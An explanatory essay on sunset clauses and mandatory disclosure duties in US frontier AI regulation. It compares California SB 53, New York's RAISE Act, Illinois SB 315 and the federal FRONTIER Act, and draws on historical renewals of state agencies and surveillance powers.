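# Sunset clauses and mandatory compliance disclosure in AI regulation

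## Expiry dates, disclosure duties and the frontier AI laws of 2026

A sunset clause ends a law, a power or an order on a set date unless someone with authority renews it. For example, a town council might let restaurants put tables on the pavement as a trial until 31 December next year. The permission then lapses unless the council votes to renew it. An ordinary law, by contrast, stays in force if the legislature does nothing. A review clause requires officials to re-examine a law by a set date, but the law stays in force even if they never act on what they find.

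A compliance disclosure duty requires a company to tell the public or an agency how it meets its legal duties and what its safety tests found. In the United States, for example, federal law requires local water suppliers to send customers a report at least once a year that lists the contaminants they detected and any breach of the legal limits. Few customers could run those tests themselves, and the supplier knows beforehand that all its customers will see any bad result.

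US lawmakers have begun to use both sunset clauses and mandatory disclosure for frontier models, which American laws and bills define as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their concern is catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, gives a typical definition of this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving weapons help that people could not get from public sources, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

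### Why AI rules attract both devices

AI rules, such as the 10^26 threshold, go out of date quickly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set that threshold in 2023 and most state bills still use it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS. Models just above the threshold may run for months without a serious incident, in which case the rules burden developers who pose little risk. More efficient training may also let a smaller model match today's frontier models without being covered by the rules.

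Lawmakers have tried several ways to keep thresholds and definitions current. In the EU, the European AI Office can designate a model below the usual threshold as posing systemic risk. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them. The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official review the thresholds at least every two years. The official could raise them by regulation but not lower them, so a small but dangerous model would stay outside the law until Congress amended it. A sunset clause is a blunter solution, because it returns the whole provision to the legislature on a known date.

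*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench a bad policy, and one that waits may leave the public exposed. Because developers hold the evidence and much of the technical expertise, the report favours letting them design their own risk practices, making them publish the evidence and giving government bodies the means to check it. Some of the co-authors have a stake in this design. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, co-led the expert group that first proposed it in California and has since joined Anthropic, a developer that the state's law covers.

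Some independent evidence casts doubt on whether developers would publish enough voluntarily. CSIS cites the 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism. The other four may have run such tests without publishing the results, but outsiders cannot tell, which is a fair part of the argument for a legal duty to disclose.

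### Who can make and enforce the rules

Congress can override state law by statute (preemption), but it has not yet done so for frontier AI. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Federal agencies can write and enforce rules, and sometimes override state law, but only within the authority Congress has given them. The Trump administration has tested this limit. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a draft statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act give way where they conflict with a federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy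 Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that Colorado rewrote its act before any court ruled on the lawsuits against it. That dispute therefore did not settle the preemption question.

State legislatures can keep passing laws until Congress acts, and White House opposition has not stopped them. Fortune (2026) reported that the Illinois frontier bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes, despite a threat from the president.

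A state attorney general is the state's chief law officer and can sue on its behalf. California's attorney general enforces the state's frontier AI law through such suits. The federal FRONTIER Act would keep a role for state attorneys general, letting those who opt in receive developers' reports and sue over violations of the act.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The American laws grew out of SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. It would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability, adopt safety protocols before training and undergo an annual outside audit. It would also have imposed duties on operators of computing clusters. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller specialised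 models might prove as dangerous. He also asked for regulation based on empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading.

Governor Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The report recommended transparency, third-party evaluation and whistleblower protections. The following month, Senator Wiener added stronger disclosure requirements for frontier companies to SB 53, a bill he had already introduced (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). By September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) was describing SB 53 as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations and as much narrower than SB 1047.

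In July, legislators amended SB 53 to make developers hire a third-party evaluator, but the final text only requires them to disclose whether they used one. Legislators also removed a provision from an early draft that would have let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the remaining provisions: a published frontier AI framework (a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk), a transparency report for each new frontier model, reports of critical safety incidents to the state, and whistleblower protection. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states.

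New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The legislature had passed the bill in June, before SB 53 took its final shape. *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) sets out the two laws side by side. Illinois came third, with SB 315. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the three statutes as apparently coordinated, with only Illinois requiring outside audits.

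The developers helped produce this convergence. Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in the Illinois negotiations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), and an OpenAI executive called the strategy "reverse federalism", in which aligned state laws set a national standard before Congress does. The agreement among the three states therefore doesn't amount to three independent judgements that these duties are the right ones.

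### Where the laws and bills stand

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Effective date | Whom it covers | Size thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law, signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | All frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Model: over 10^26 operations. Large developer: over $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, signed December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Same two thresholds as California |
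| Illinois SB 315 | Law, signed 6 July 2026 | Annual audits start in 2028 | Frontier developers, with some duties for their auditors | Model: over 10^26 operations |
| California AB 2013 (training data) | Law, signed September 2024 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | None |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Law | 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | 10^23 operations for basic duties; 10^25, or designation by the AI Office, for the full set |
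| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026, since split into separate bills | None | Frontier developers | Large developer: over $500 million in revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In committee in the House; sponsor has announced a rewrite | Main duties one year after enactment | Frontier developers in three tiers | Model: over 10^26 operations. Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion. Both measured over 36 months |

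California's SB 53 went into effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after its passage, according to the UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. CSIS gives the date as January 2027, which is when New York's law takes effect.

AB 2013 requires developers of any size to post high-level summaries of their training data. Unlike the other American entries, it does not concern catastrophic risk, but it matters here because federal preemption could reach it. Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern outside assessors. SB 813 proposed state recognition for private bodies that vouch for a developer's risk controls, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state.

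Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models trained with more than 10^26 operations in May 2026, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those numbers, the EU's strictest rules would cover about six times as many models as the American ones. But developers seldom publish their training compute, so the count of three is better read as a minimum.

The size tests also select different companies. A young laboratory that had spent $2 billion on training over three years and sold $100 million of services would count as large under the FRONTIER Act but not in California, which looks only at annual revenue. A profitable software company that trained one frontier model for $300 million would be large in California but not under the federal bill. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the bill, defended the spending test in a statement from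 Rep. Jay Obernolte's office as a way to reach the handful of companies that build the most powerful models while sparing start-ups. Spending seems the better proxy for a law about catastrophic risk, since a model's capabilities depend on what went into it and hardly at all on the company's sales.

The two federal entries are stages of one effort. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a 269-page draft. According to LawAI, it would have put the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of the bill's transparency rules and licensed outside verifiers. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would also have preempted state laws on how developers build models, but only for three years. A single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors divided it. *11 AI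 Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven pieces cleared the House Science Committee in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Its preemption covers only risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, a narrower range of subjects than the draft's, but it has no end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of statute the preemption targets. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a different version with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of that month.

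None of this is likely to become law soon. A new Congress, with a Democratic majority in the House, convenes on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then die, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. At a Washington panel in December, two of the three speakers doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). For now, the binding American rules on frontier developers are state rules.

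### How disclosure feeds a renewal decision

A legislature deciding whether to renew a law needs to know how the law has worked, and for frontier AI, companies hold most of that knowledge. Disclosure duties make them share some of it. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and they expect California to strengthen the law as evidence comes in.

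The expiry date has to fit the disclosure timetable, though. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would publish their first frameworks and commission their first compliance audits within a year of enactment, and would repeat the audits annually. If Congress added the June draft's three-year limit, its members would have two rounds of audit reports to read before expiry, and the third would be due at about the same time as the expiry date. With an eighteen-month limit they would have only one round, so they could not see whether anything had improved.

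The reports would also have to be relevant to the question up for renewal. Audits of whether developers followed their own frameworks could help Congress judge the federal duties, but they would help much less in deciding whether to keep preempting the states, the part of the June draft that had the three-year limit. For that decision, Congress would want to know what the displaced state laws would have cost and what problems they would have caught, which no developer's safety report covers.

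## How a sunset clause is built and when it does better than a permanent law

The drafters of a sunset clause must set an expiration date and decide how much of the law expires and whether an event could end it sooner. They must also decide who reviews the law's results, how the legislature can renew it, and what happens to penalties and lawsuits still pending when it expires.

### What expires, and when

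Congress has put expiry dates on whole statutes, parts of statutes and agencies. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) collects examples going back to the founding. The whole Sedition Act of 1798 expired on 3 March 1801. In the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, Congress scheduled about half of the new powers to expire in 2005 and gave the rest no expiry date. In 1974, Congress created the Federal Energy Administration and scheduled it to close on 30 June 1976. A single order can also expire, as when a governor closes a beach for thirty days.

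What expires determines who gains if the legislature does nothing. If a reporting duty lapses, developers escape it without winning a vote. If only the preemption of state law lapses, as in the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, developers face state rules again unless they can win a majority to extend the preemption.

The length of the term is harder to get right. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) argues that a law should ideally end when it starts to cost more than it is worth, but that legislators can rarely predict when that will be. It cites Frank Fagan, a law and economics scholar, who reasons that faster change calls for shorter terms. Shorter terms also mean paying for reviews and new legislation more often.

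The length of the term affects how people behave before the law expires. Gersen points out that opponents of a three-year law have little reason to spend money on repealing it in the second year, because they can wait and block its renewal. A ten-year law looks permanent in its early years, so lobbyists treat it as permanent. The exact end date matters too. Congress wrote the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 to last five years and then until the end of its next session, so that it would not lapse while members were away, but repealed it after three years.

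Most sunset clauses end a law on a set date, but a drafter can use an event instead. For example, a state could end its reporting duty once a federal agency certifies that a national reporting system is running. This ties how long the law lasts to the reason for having it. However, someone then has to decide whether the event has happened. Unlike with a set date, companies may not know whether the duty still applies while officials argue about it.

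### Who reviews the law, and what vote renews it

In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, says that legislators writing a sunset clause for an AI law can set an evaluation period, the criteria for judging the law and the vote that extends it. They can also decide whether an extended law gets another expiry date or becomes permanent. He warns that a vague clause, or one that gives evaluators too little support, leaves companies unsure whether the law will survive and how far to adapt to it.

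He suggests that university AI law centres could act as independent evaluators. They could read published frameworks and transparency reports. But much of the evidence on whether an incident-reporting duty works would be in an agency's confidential files, so the clause would also have to give the evaluators access to those files.

Renewing a federal statute normally takes the same steps as passing a new one. Both houses must approve it, and the president must sign it or Congress must override the veto. This gives a sunset clause much of its force. When the First Congress debated an end date for a tariff law, Elbridge Gerry argued that without one, the president or a single house could block repeal. With an end date, either can block renewal instead, so the blocking power shifts from the law's supporters to its opponents.

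Drafters can make a renewal vote easier to get. In 1979 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a schedule for reviewing groups of federal agencies, under which the president would send recommendations to Congress. If the committees did not act within a year, the recommendations would go straight to a vote in each house. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar 2019) describes other devices lawmakers have developed to get around gridlock, including procedures that remove the threat of a filibuster.

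A drafter could also try to make renewal harder, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote. Such a requirement would probably not hold, because American courts accept that one legislature cannot bind the next. A later majority could repeal it by ordinary legislation and then renew the law.

### What survives expiry

A savings clause preserves duties, penalties or lawsuits after the law that created them ends. Drafters can easily forget it because it matters only once the law has ended.

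Suppose a state requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, with a penalty of up to $1 million, and the law expires on 31 December 2029. In October 2029 someone steals a model's weights, and the developer does not report it. The state attorney general finds out in November and sues for the penalty. The case is still open on 1 January 2030, when the developer asks the judge to dismiss it because the statute that authorised the penalty has expired. Under the traditional common-law rule, the judge would have to agree unless the legislature had preserved such cases, which it could have done with one sentence stating that expiry does not affect earlier violations. Without that sentence, developers would have good reason to delay lawsuits and little reason to obey the law in its final months.

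The Bankruptcy Act of 1800 allowed cases already under way to finish after the law expired. It provided that expiry would not prevent "the complete execution of any commission" already issued, a commission being the order that started a bankruptcy case.

Congress has since passed a general rule, 1 U.S.C. § 109, which preserves penalties and liabilities under an expired federal law unless that law expressly provides otherwise, so the federal version of the example above would probably survive. A state case would depend on the state's own general rule, and if that rule mentioned only repeal, the two sides could argue about whether expiry counts. A specific savings clause is easy to add and avoids the argument.

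A disclosure law needs to keep more than its penalties in force after it expires. If whistleblower protection ended with the law, a company could dismiss an employee once it expired for a violation she had reported in its last month. The agency would also still hold reports that developers had filed in confidence. If the rule shielding them from public-records requests had lapsed, details of a company's security weaknesses could become public.

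### How a review clause differs

The Communications Act, for example, has a review clause. The Federal Communications Commission must review its telecommunications rules in every even-numbered year and decide whether competition has made any of them unnecessary, but the rules remain in force if it does nothing.

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on review. Schrepel notes in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025) that the European Commission must review the rules on prohibited and high-risk AI every year and the governance rules every four years. The Commission "may" also propose changes in response to technological breakthroughs or new risks to health and safety, but it doesn't have to.

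Reviews can matter when officials take them seriously. Frazier reports that nine US agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed few of them. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies up to 2014 found that the agencies revised, clarified or eliminated text 90% of the time. That figure may overstate the reviews' effect, since clarifying a sentence may not change what anyone has to do. Still, the difference between the two findings suggests that the results of a review clause depend a lot on who is in office.

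Neglect can leave an outdated law in force under a review clause, or let a useful one expire under a sunset clause.

### The case for temporary laws

Alexander Hamilton made an early version of the argument for sunset clauses in *Federalist* 26. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Hamilton thought this would force Congress to debate regularly whether the country needed an army. Legislators would have to vote in front of their constituents, and the opposition could raise the alarm each time.

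Gersen adds that legislators often guess wrong about new risks, and a sunset clause lets them use what they have learned when they decide again a few years later. This helps most when the first decision is uncertain. If legislators were probably right the first time, a sunset clause makes them do the work of passing the same policy twice and gives its opponents an easy chance to end it.

He also thinks that temporary laws can compensate for panic. People tend to overestimate a risk just after a vivid disaster, and politicians find it hard to resist their demands. A temporary law lets a legislature respond at once without committing itself for decades. It puts off the long-term decision until people are calmer, though it does not correct anyone's beliefs.

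His last argument on information concerns lobbyists, who often know more than legislators do. If lobbyists have to return every few years, legislators can punish those who misled them the last time. He compares this to venture capital, where investors release money in stages and can stop funding a start-up that disappoints them.

Legislators have to pass a temporary law more than once, but they spend less effort defending it from repeal in between. Gersen concludes that the total effort could be higher or lower than for a permanent law.

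A legislature can also pass a temporary law mainly to learn from it. Sofia Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) examines such laws alongside sunset clauses. In a typical experiment, the legislature tries a rule on a limited group for a set period and then evaluates it. For example, a state might require half of the large frontier developers to undergo outside audits for three years and compare their incident reports with those of the other half. With so few developers, though, the comparison would be weak.

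### What the critics say

Kysar objects that legislators can already correct a permanent law by amending or repealing it. She cites a US ban on travel by HIV-positive foreigners, which Congress wrote into statute in 1993 and lifted in 2008, once scientists agreed that such travel posed little health risk. The ban's fifteen years in statute also show why some people want sunset clauses.

Her point about panic is stronger. People can underreact to new risks as well as overreact, because they dismiss evidence that contradicts their views, resist giving up benefits they already have and pay too little attention to distant losses. Lawmakers took decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. If the public tends to underreact to a danger, the few safety laws that pass are more likely to be worth keeping, and making them expire would be a mistake.

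Kysar also argues that expiry dates enrich lobbyists and legislators. Interest groups have to lobby again before each date, and legislators can collect campaign contributions every time. A threat to let a law lapse is more credible than a threat to repeal one, because it requires no votes. She quotes a tax lobbyist whose method was to promise clients a fight for a permanent tax break, settle for a one-year extension, and sign them up again for the next year.

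Gersen replies that interest groups will pay less for a temporary law because they get less from it. Suppose a law is worth v a year to a company, and each year's benefit counts for δ times as much as the previous year's. A permanent law is then worth v/(1 − δ), or 10v if δ is 0.9. At the same δ, a three-year law with no chance of renewal is worth v + 0.9v + 0.81v, or 2.71v, so the company should be willing to pay only about a quarter as much for it. Kysar answers that campaign finance law caps what a legislator can accept at one time, which makes several small payments more attractive than one large one.

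Her evidence on lobbying comes mostly from tax breaks, whose beneficiaries want renewal. A company with a safety reporting duty may want the duty to end. Each expiry date would let it offer to support renewal in return for weaker duties. Members of the public each have much less at stake and are unlikely to organise as effectively.

Temporary laws may also discourage companies from investing in compliance. Suppose a developer could spend $12 million on software that automates its incident reports and saves $3 million a year in staff time. The software would take four years to pay for itself, so if the law expired after two years, the developer would probably keep writing the reports by hand unless it expected a renewal.

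Gersen accepts this problem and points out that if companies do the minimum because they expect a law to end, legislators will see poor results and may let it expire, even though a permanent version would have worked. He concludes that temporary laws produce better evidence when they don't affect companies' incentives and only give outside research time to develop. For frontier AI, this suggests putting an expiry date on the 10^26 threshold before putting one on the duty to report incidents. Researchers can study whether smaller models have become dangerous whatever the law requires, but how well reporting works depends on what developers invest in it.

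Kysar and Gersen disagree less than it first appears. Kysar wants a presumption against sunset clauses, but a weaker one for emergencies and experiments. Gersen wants a presumption in their favour, mainly for newly recognised risks. A frontier AI law could fall under both Kysar's exceptions and Gersen's newly recognised risks.

### Fixed dates or other triggers for AI laws

In *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*, Frazier favours fixed expiry dates and offers a model clause: "This law expires in two years unless renewed." He worries about rules that outlive their purpose, such as the requirement that truck drivers put warning triangles on the road when they stop, which makes little sense for a driverless truck.

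He would pair the sunset with a "sunrise clause", which delays enforcement until the government is ready, for example until the agency has staff and money. He points to California's privacy agency, which missed its deadlines for writing rules and then had enforcement delayed further by a court. The sunset period should start when enforcement does. If the two years started when the governor signed the law and the agency took eighteen months to get ready, legislators would have at most six months of evidence.

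Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, prefers triggers. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, he proposes that legislators write rules now for several possible futures and have events determine which ones apply. Some duties would become steadily stricter as models improved, while others would start at a set point. For example, the law could ban developers from training models on material about human psychological weaknesses once the models reached a chosen benchmark. He argues that developers would have more stability because they would know in advance which rules were coming.

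Skladany's scheme would work only if legislators could predict which measurements will matter and developers reported them honestly. A developer that knew a certain test score would trigger a burdensome duty would have a reason to test its model less thoroughly. The scheme would therefore need mandatory disclosure, and probably outside testing. Most of its triggers turn duties on rather than off, so they do little to remove rules that are no longer useful.

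Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, also wants changes in the world to trigger reviews. He studied eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 and found that only the European Commission can start revisions under them. He would set thresholds in advance and let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups demand a review when one is crossed. Schrepel thinks that review cycles of three to five years are far too slow for AI. An early review still leaves the rule in place unless someone changes it, so it differs from a sunset clause, although his call for "controlled obsolescence and renewal" sounds close to one.

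A legislature could set a fixed expiry date and also require an earlier review if, say, a developer reported a serious loss of control. Companies would still know when the law expires, and legislators could look at new evidence before then.

### A small model of the choice

This model is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose a law turns out to be good with probability p and bad otherwise. Keeping a good law after the expiry date is worth G, and keeping a bad one does harm B. If the law is permanent, the legislature keeps it when it is good and repeals it with probability r when it is bad. If it has a sunset clause, the legislature renews a good law with probability q and a bad law with probability s. The two versions are identical before the expiry date, so the model counts only what happens afterwards.

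The permanent law is worth pG − (1 − p)(1 − r)B on average, and the law with a sunset clause is worth pqG − (1 − p)sB. Subtracting one from the other shows that the sunset does better when

(1 − p)B(1 − r − s) > p(1 − q)G.

The left side is what the legislature saves when a sunset clause ends bad laws that it would not have repealed, and the right side is what it loses by failing to renew good ones.

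Suppose the law has a 60% chance of being good (p = 0.6), and G and B are both 10. The legislature would repeal a bad permanent law 20% of the time (r = 0.2). With a sunset, it would renew good laws 70% of the time (q = 0.7) and bad ones 10% of the time (s = 0.1). The permanent law is worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8, and the sunset is worth 4.2 − 0.4 = 3.8. If the legislature renews good laws only half the time, the sunset is worth 2.6, less than the permanent law. The table changes one assumption at a time.

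| Assumptions | Permanent law | Sunset | Value of q at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 2.8 | 3.8 | 0.53 |
| Good laws renewed half the time (q = 0.5) | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.53 |
| Law more likely to be good (p = 0.8) | 6.4 | 5.4 | 0.83 |
| Good law worth twice as much (G = 20) | 8.8 | 8.0 | 0.77 |
| Bad permanent laws easier to repeal (r = 0.5) | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.73 |

The row for p = 0.8 fits Gersen's view that sunsets suit uncertain policies, because a legislature that is fairly sure of its law gains less from an expiry date. The row for G = 20 is relevant to catastrophic risk, where a good safety law might prevent a disaster and letting it lapse by accident could do great harm. The legislature then has to be very reliable at renewing good laws for a sunset to be worthwhile.

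The model leaves out the cost of extra votes, but it can account for the critics' other objections. Lobbying can raise s if companies secure the renewal of bad laws, or lower q if they block the renewal of good ones. Companies that underinvest in compliance also lower q, because they make good laws look like failures.

A harder problem for sunsets is that renewal may have little to do with how well a law has worked. Oh (2015), in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, argues that renewal depends on the permanent policy that would return if the law expired, and on whether key legislators can accept that policy. For example, a senator who dislikes state AI laws may vote to renew federal preemption however badly the federal rules have performed, because the state laws would otherwise return.

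If that is right, q and s could be about the same. In the starting example, if the legislature renewed good and bad laws at the same rate, a sunset clause would be worth at most 2, even if every law were renewed, compared with 2.8 for the permanent law.

Whether a sunset clause does better than a permanent law depends mainly on whether the legislature can tell good laws from bad ones and how reliably it renews the good ones. Published evidence and a guaranteed vote can help with both. A legislature that often misses its deadlines would do better with a permanent law and a review clause, at least for rules that protect people from serious harm.

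## What happened when other expiring laws came up for renewal

For fifty years, American legislators have decided whether to renew state agencies, and for more than twenty, whether to renew surveillance powers. A very recent case involves a law on sharing information about cyberattacks.

### State sunset programmes

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, after the local chapter of Common Cause, a citizens' lobby, had struggled to reform the state's regulators. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) recounts that William O. Douglas had already advised President Roosevelt to abolish every agency within ten years of its creation, before the industry it regulated could capture it, but Roosevelt laughed and did nothing.

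Under Colorado's current process, a state office reviews a regulator before its end date, and the legislature must pass a bill to keep the regulator. If it doesn't, the regulator has one year to wind up its affairs, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*.

Thirty-six states had adopted some version of a sunset law by 1982, but twelve of them had stopped using it by 1990. Those twelve complained about the cost, heavy lobbying, low public participation and how few agencies closed. In 2002 McMurtry counted at least 18 states with active sunset laws and at least 13 that had repealed, suspended or neglected theirs. Another 13 had never passed one, and most of the remaining six had replaced theirs with another kind of review.

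Estimates of the share of agencies closed under sunset laws depend on who counted and what they counted. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens 1982), a survey for Common Cause of the 35 states that then had such laws, reports that they had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies and closed almost one in five. Common Cause had campaigned for these laws, and the officials who answered its questions ran the reviews.

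Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, found a similar closure rate of 21% in eleven states, or 104 closures in 505 reviews. But Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees, accounted for 79 of the closures. Without Ohio the rate was about 11%, and Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware closed nothing. Regulation can also continue after a closure. Maryland abolished its board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, but kept regulating them through a committee of the nursing board.

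Stephens reported that the reviews cost an average of nearly $12,000 and took a median of 500 staff hours each, and half the states said they took too long. A third of the states heard only from members of the licensed professions. Almost half said they lacked good information on how agencies were performing, so a deadline alone didn't give them the evidence they needed.

Baugus and Bose also cite a 2009 doctoral thesis by Jonathan Waller, which found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than other states. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

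### The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission

Texas followed Colorado in 1977 and built the programme that later federal proposals copied. Its Sunset Advisory Commission has five senators, five representatives and two members of the public. The commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 agencies and other bodies on its schedule, most of which come up for review every 12 years.

A review begins with the agency's own report on its problems. The commission has about 30 staff, who spend three to eight months on each agency and then publish recommendations, according to its *What does "Sunset" mean?*. The members hold a public hearing and vote, and staff help turn the decisions into a bill. State law lists the questions to ask, such as whether another agency does the same work and whether a lighter rule would protect the public just as well.

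The commission has completed 603 reviews since 1977. It says these led the legislature to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright (7% of reviews) and to merge or transfer another 54 (9%). Baugus and Bose's figures for 2006 to 2013, 14 closures in 79 reviews (18%), are close to the combined 16%. The split between abolitions and mergers or transfers is less reliable. In 2001 the commission reported 44 outright abolitions, two more than it claims today, so it must have reclassified some.

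These percentages also understate how often an agency closes when closure is possible, because the reviews include repeat reviews and bodies that the legislature has exempted from closure. In the 2024–25 cycle, nine of the 12 bodies the commission reviewed were exempt.

Reviewers found that the Texas Lottery Commission had been passive in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. The legislature passed neither of the bills that would have continued it, so it ceased to exist on 1 September 2025. Legislators moved the lottery to the state's licensing department and gave it a new expiry date in 2029.

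The commission claims to have saved $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the legislature spent on it. It reached that total by adding up estimates of what its changes would save. For example, its *Impact of Sunset Reviews* puts the net savings from the 2025 session at $135 million over five years, which depends on a single staff estimate that placing prisoners in rehabilitation programmes faster will save $147 million. In 2001 the commission claimed $42.50 for every dollar, which suggests that the easiest savings came early.

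Closing agencies is a small part of what the reviews do. Since 2001 the legislature has adopted 80% of the commission's recommendations for changes to state law. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, objects that legislators have to pass these bills to keep agencies open, which gives special interests a chance to enlarge government. The foundation wants to remove the threat of automatic closure.

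Expiry dates in Texas have therefore usually led to a real review, but some agencies have nearly expired. In 2009 the bill to continue the state's transport department failed, and legislators had to return for a special session to save it, according to the Texas Comptroller.

### The PATRIOT Act and Section 702

In 1978 the Senate voted 87 to 1 for a similar system, which would have required Congress to review most federal programmes at least every ten years, but the bill never became law. Congress still puts expiry dates on individual laws, but it has no body like the Texas commission to review them.

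Two surveillance powers have also come up for renewal. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let the FBI obtain business records with a secret court's approval. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Agencies also pick up messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners, and the FBI can search those messages.

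| Power | When Congress acted | New end date | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215 | December 2005 | 3 February 2006 | None |
| | February 2006 | 10 March 2006 | None |
| | March 2006 | 31 December 2009 | New safeguards and audits; 14 other temporary powers became permanent |
| | December 2009 | 28 February 2010 | None |
| | February 2010 | 28 February 2011 | None |
| | February 2011 | 27 May 2011 | None |
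| | May 2011 | 1 June 2015 | None |
| | June 2015 | 15 December 2019 | End of bulk collection of phone records |
| | November 2019 | 15 March 2020 | None |
| Section 702 | December 2012 | 31 December 2017 | None |
| | December 2017 | 19 January 2018 | None |
| | January 2018 | 31 December 2023 | Court order for some FBI searches in criminal cases |
| | December 2023 | 19 April 2024 | None |
| | April 2024 | April 2026 | Stricter approval and record-keeping for FBI searches |

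Ten of these fourteen extensions changed only the expiration date. They lasted from weeks to years, and Congress usually passed them because it had run out of time to agree on anything else.

Reports to Congress did little to change the terms. In 2006 Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the use of section 215. He published his reports in 2007 and 2008, but the next four extensions left the power unchanged. Members of Congress could also read a classified description of a programme that used section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public did not learn of it until Edward Snowden, a government contractor, leaked documents in June 2013.

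After the leak, an official oversight board reported finding no terrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. A federal appeals court then ruled that section 215 did not authorise the programme. Section 215 lapsed for a day in June 2015 before Congress renewed it and banned bulk collection. It expired in March 2020, after the House and Senate failed to agree on further changes. Investigators could still use it in cases already under way.

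Publicity also mattered when Section 702 came up for renewal. In 2023 officials released a court opinion describing improper FBI searches, including one covering 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The 2024 renewal tightened the rules on searches, but the House rejected a warrant requirement in a 212–212 tie.

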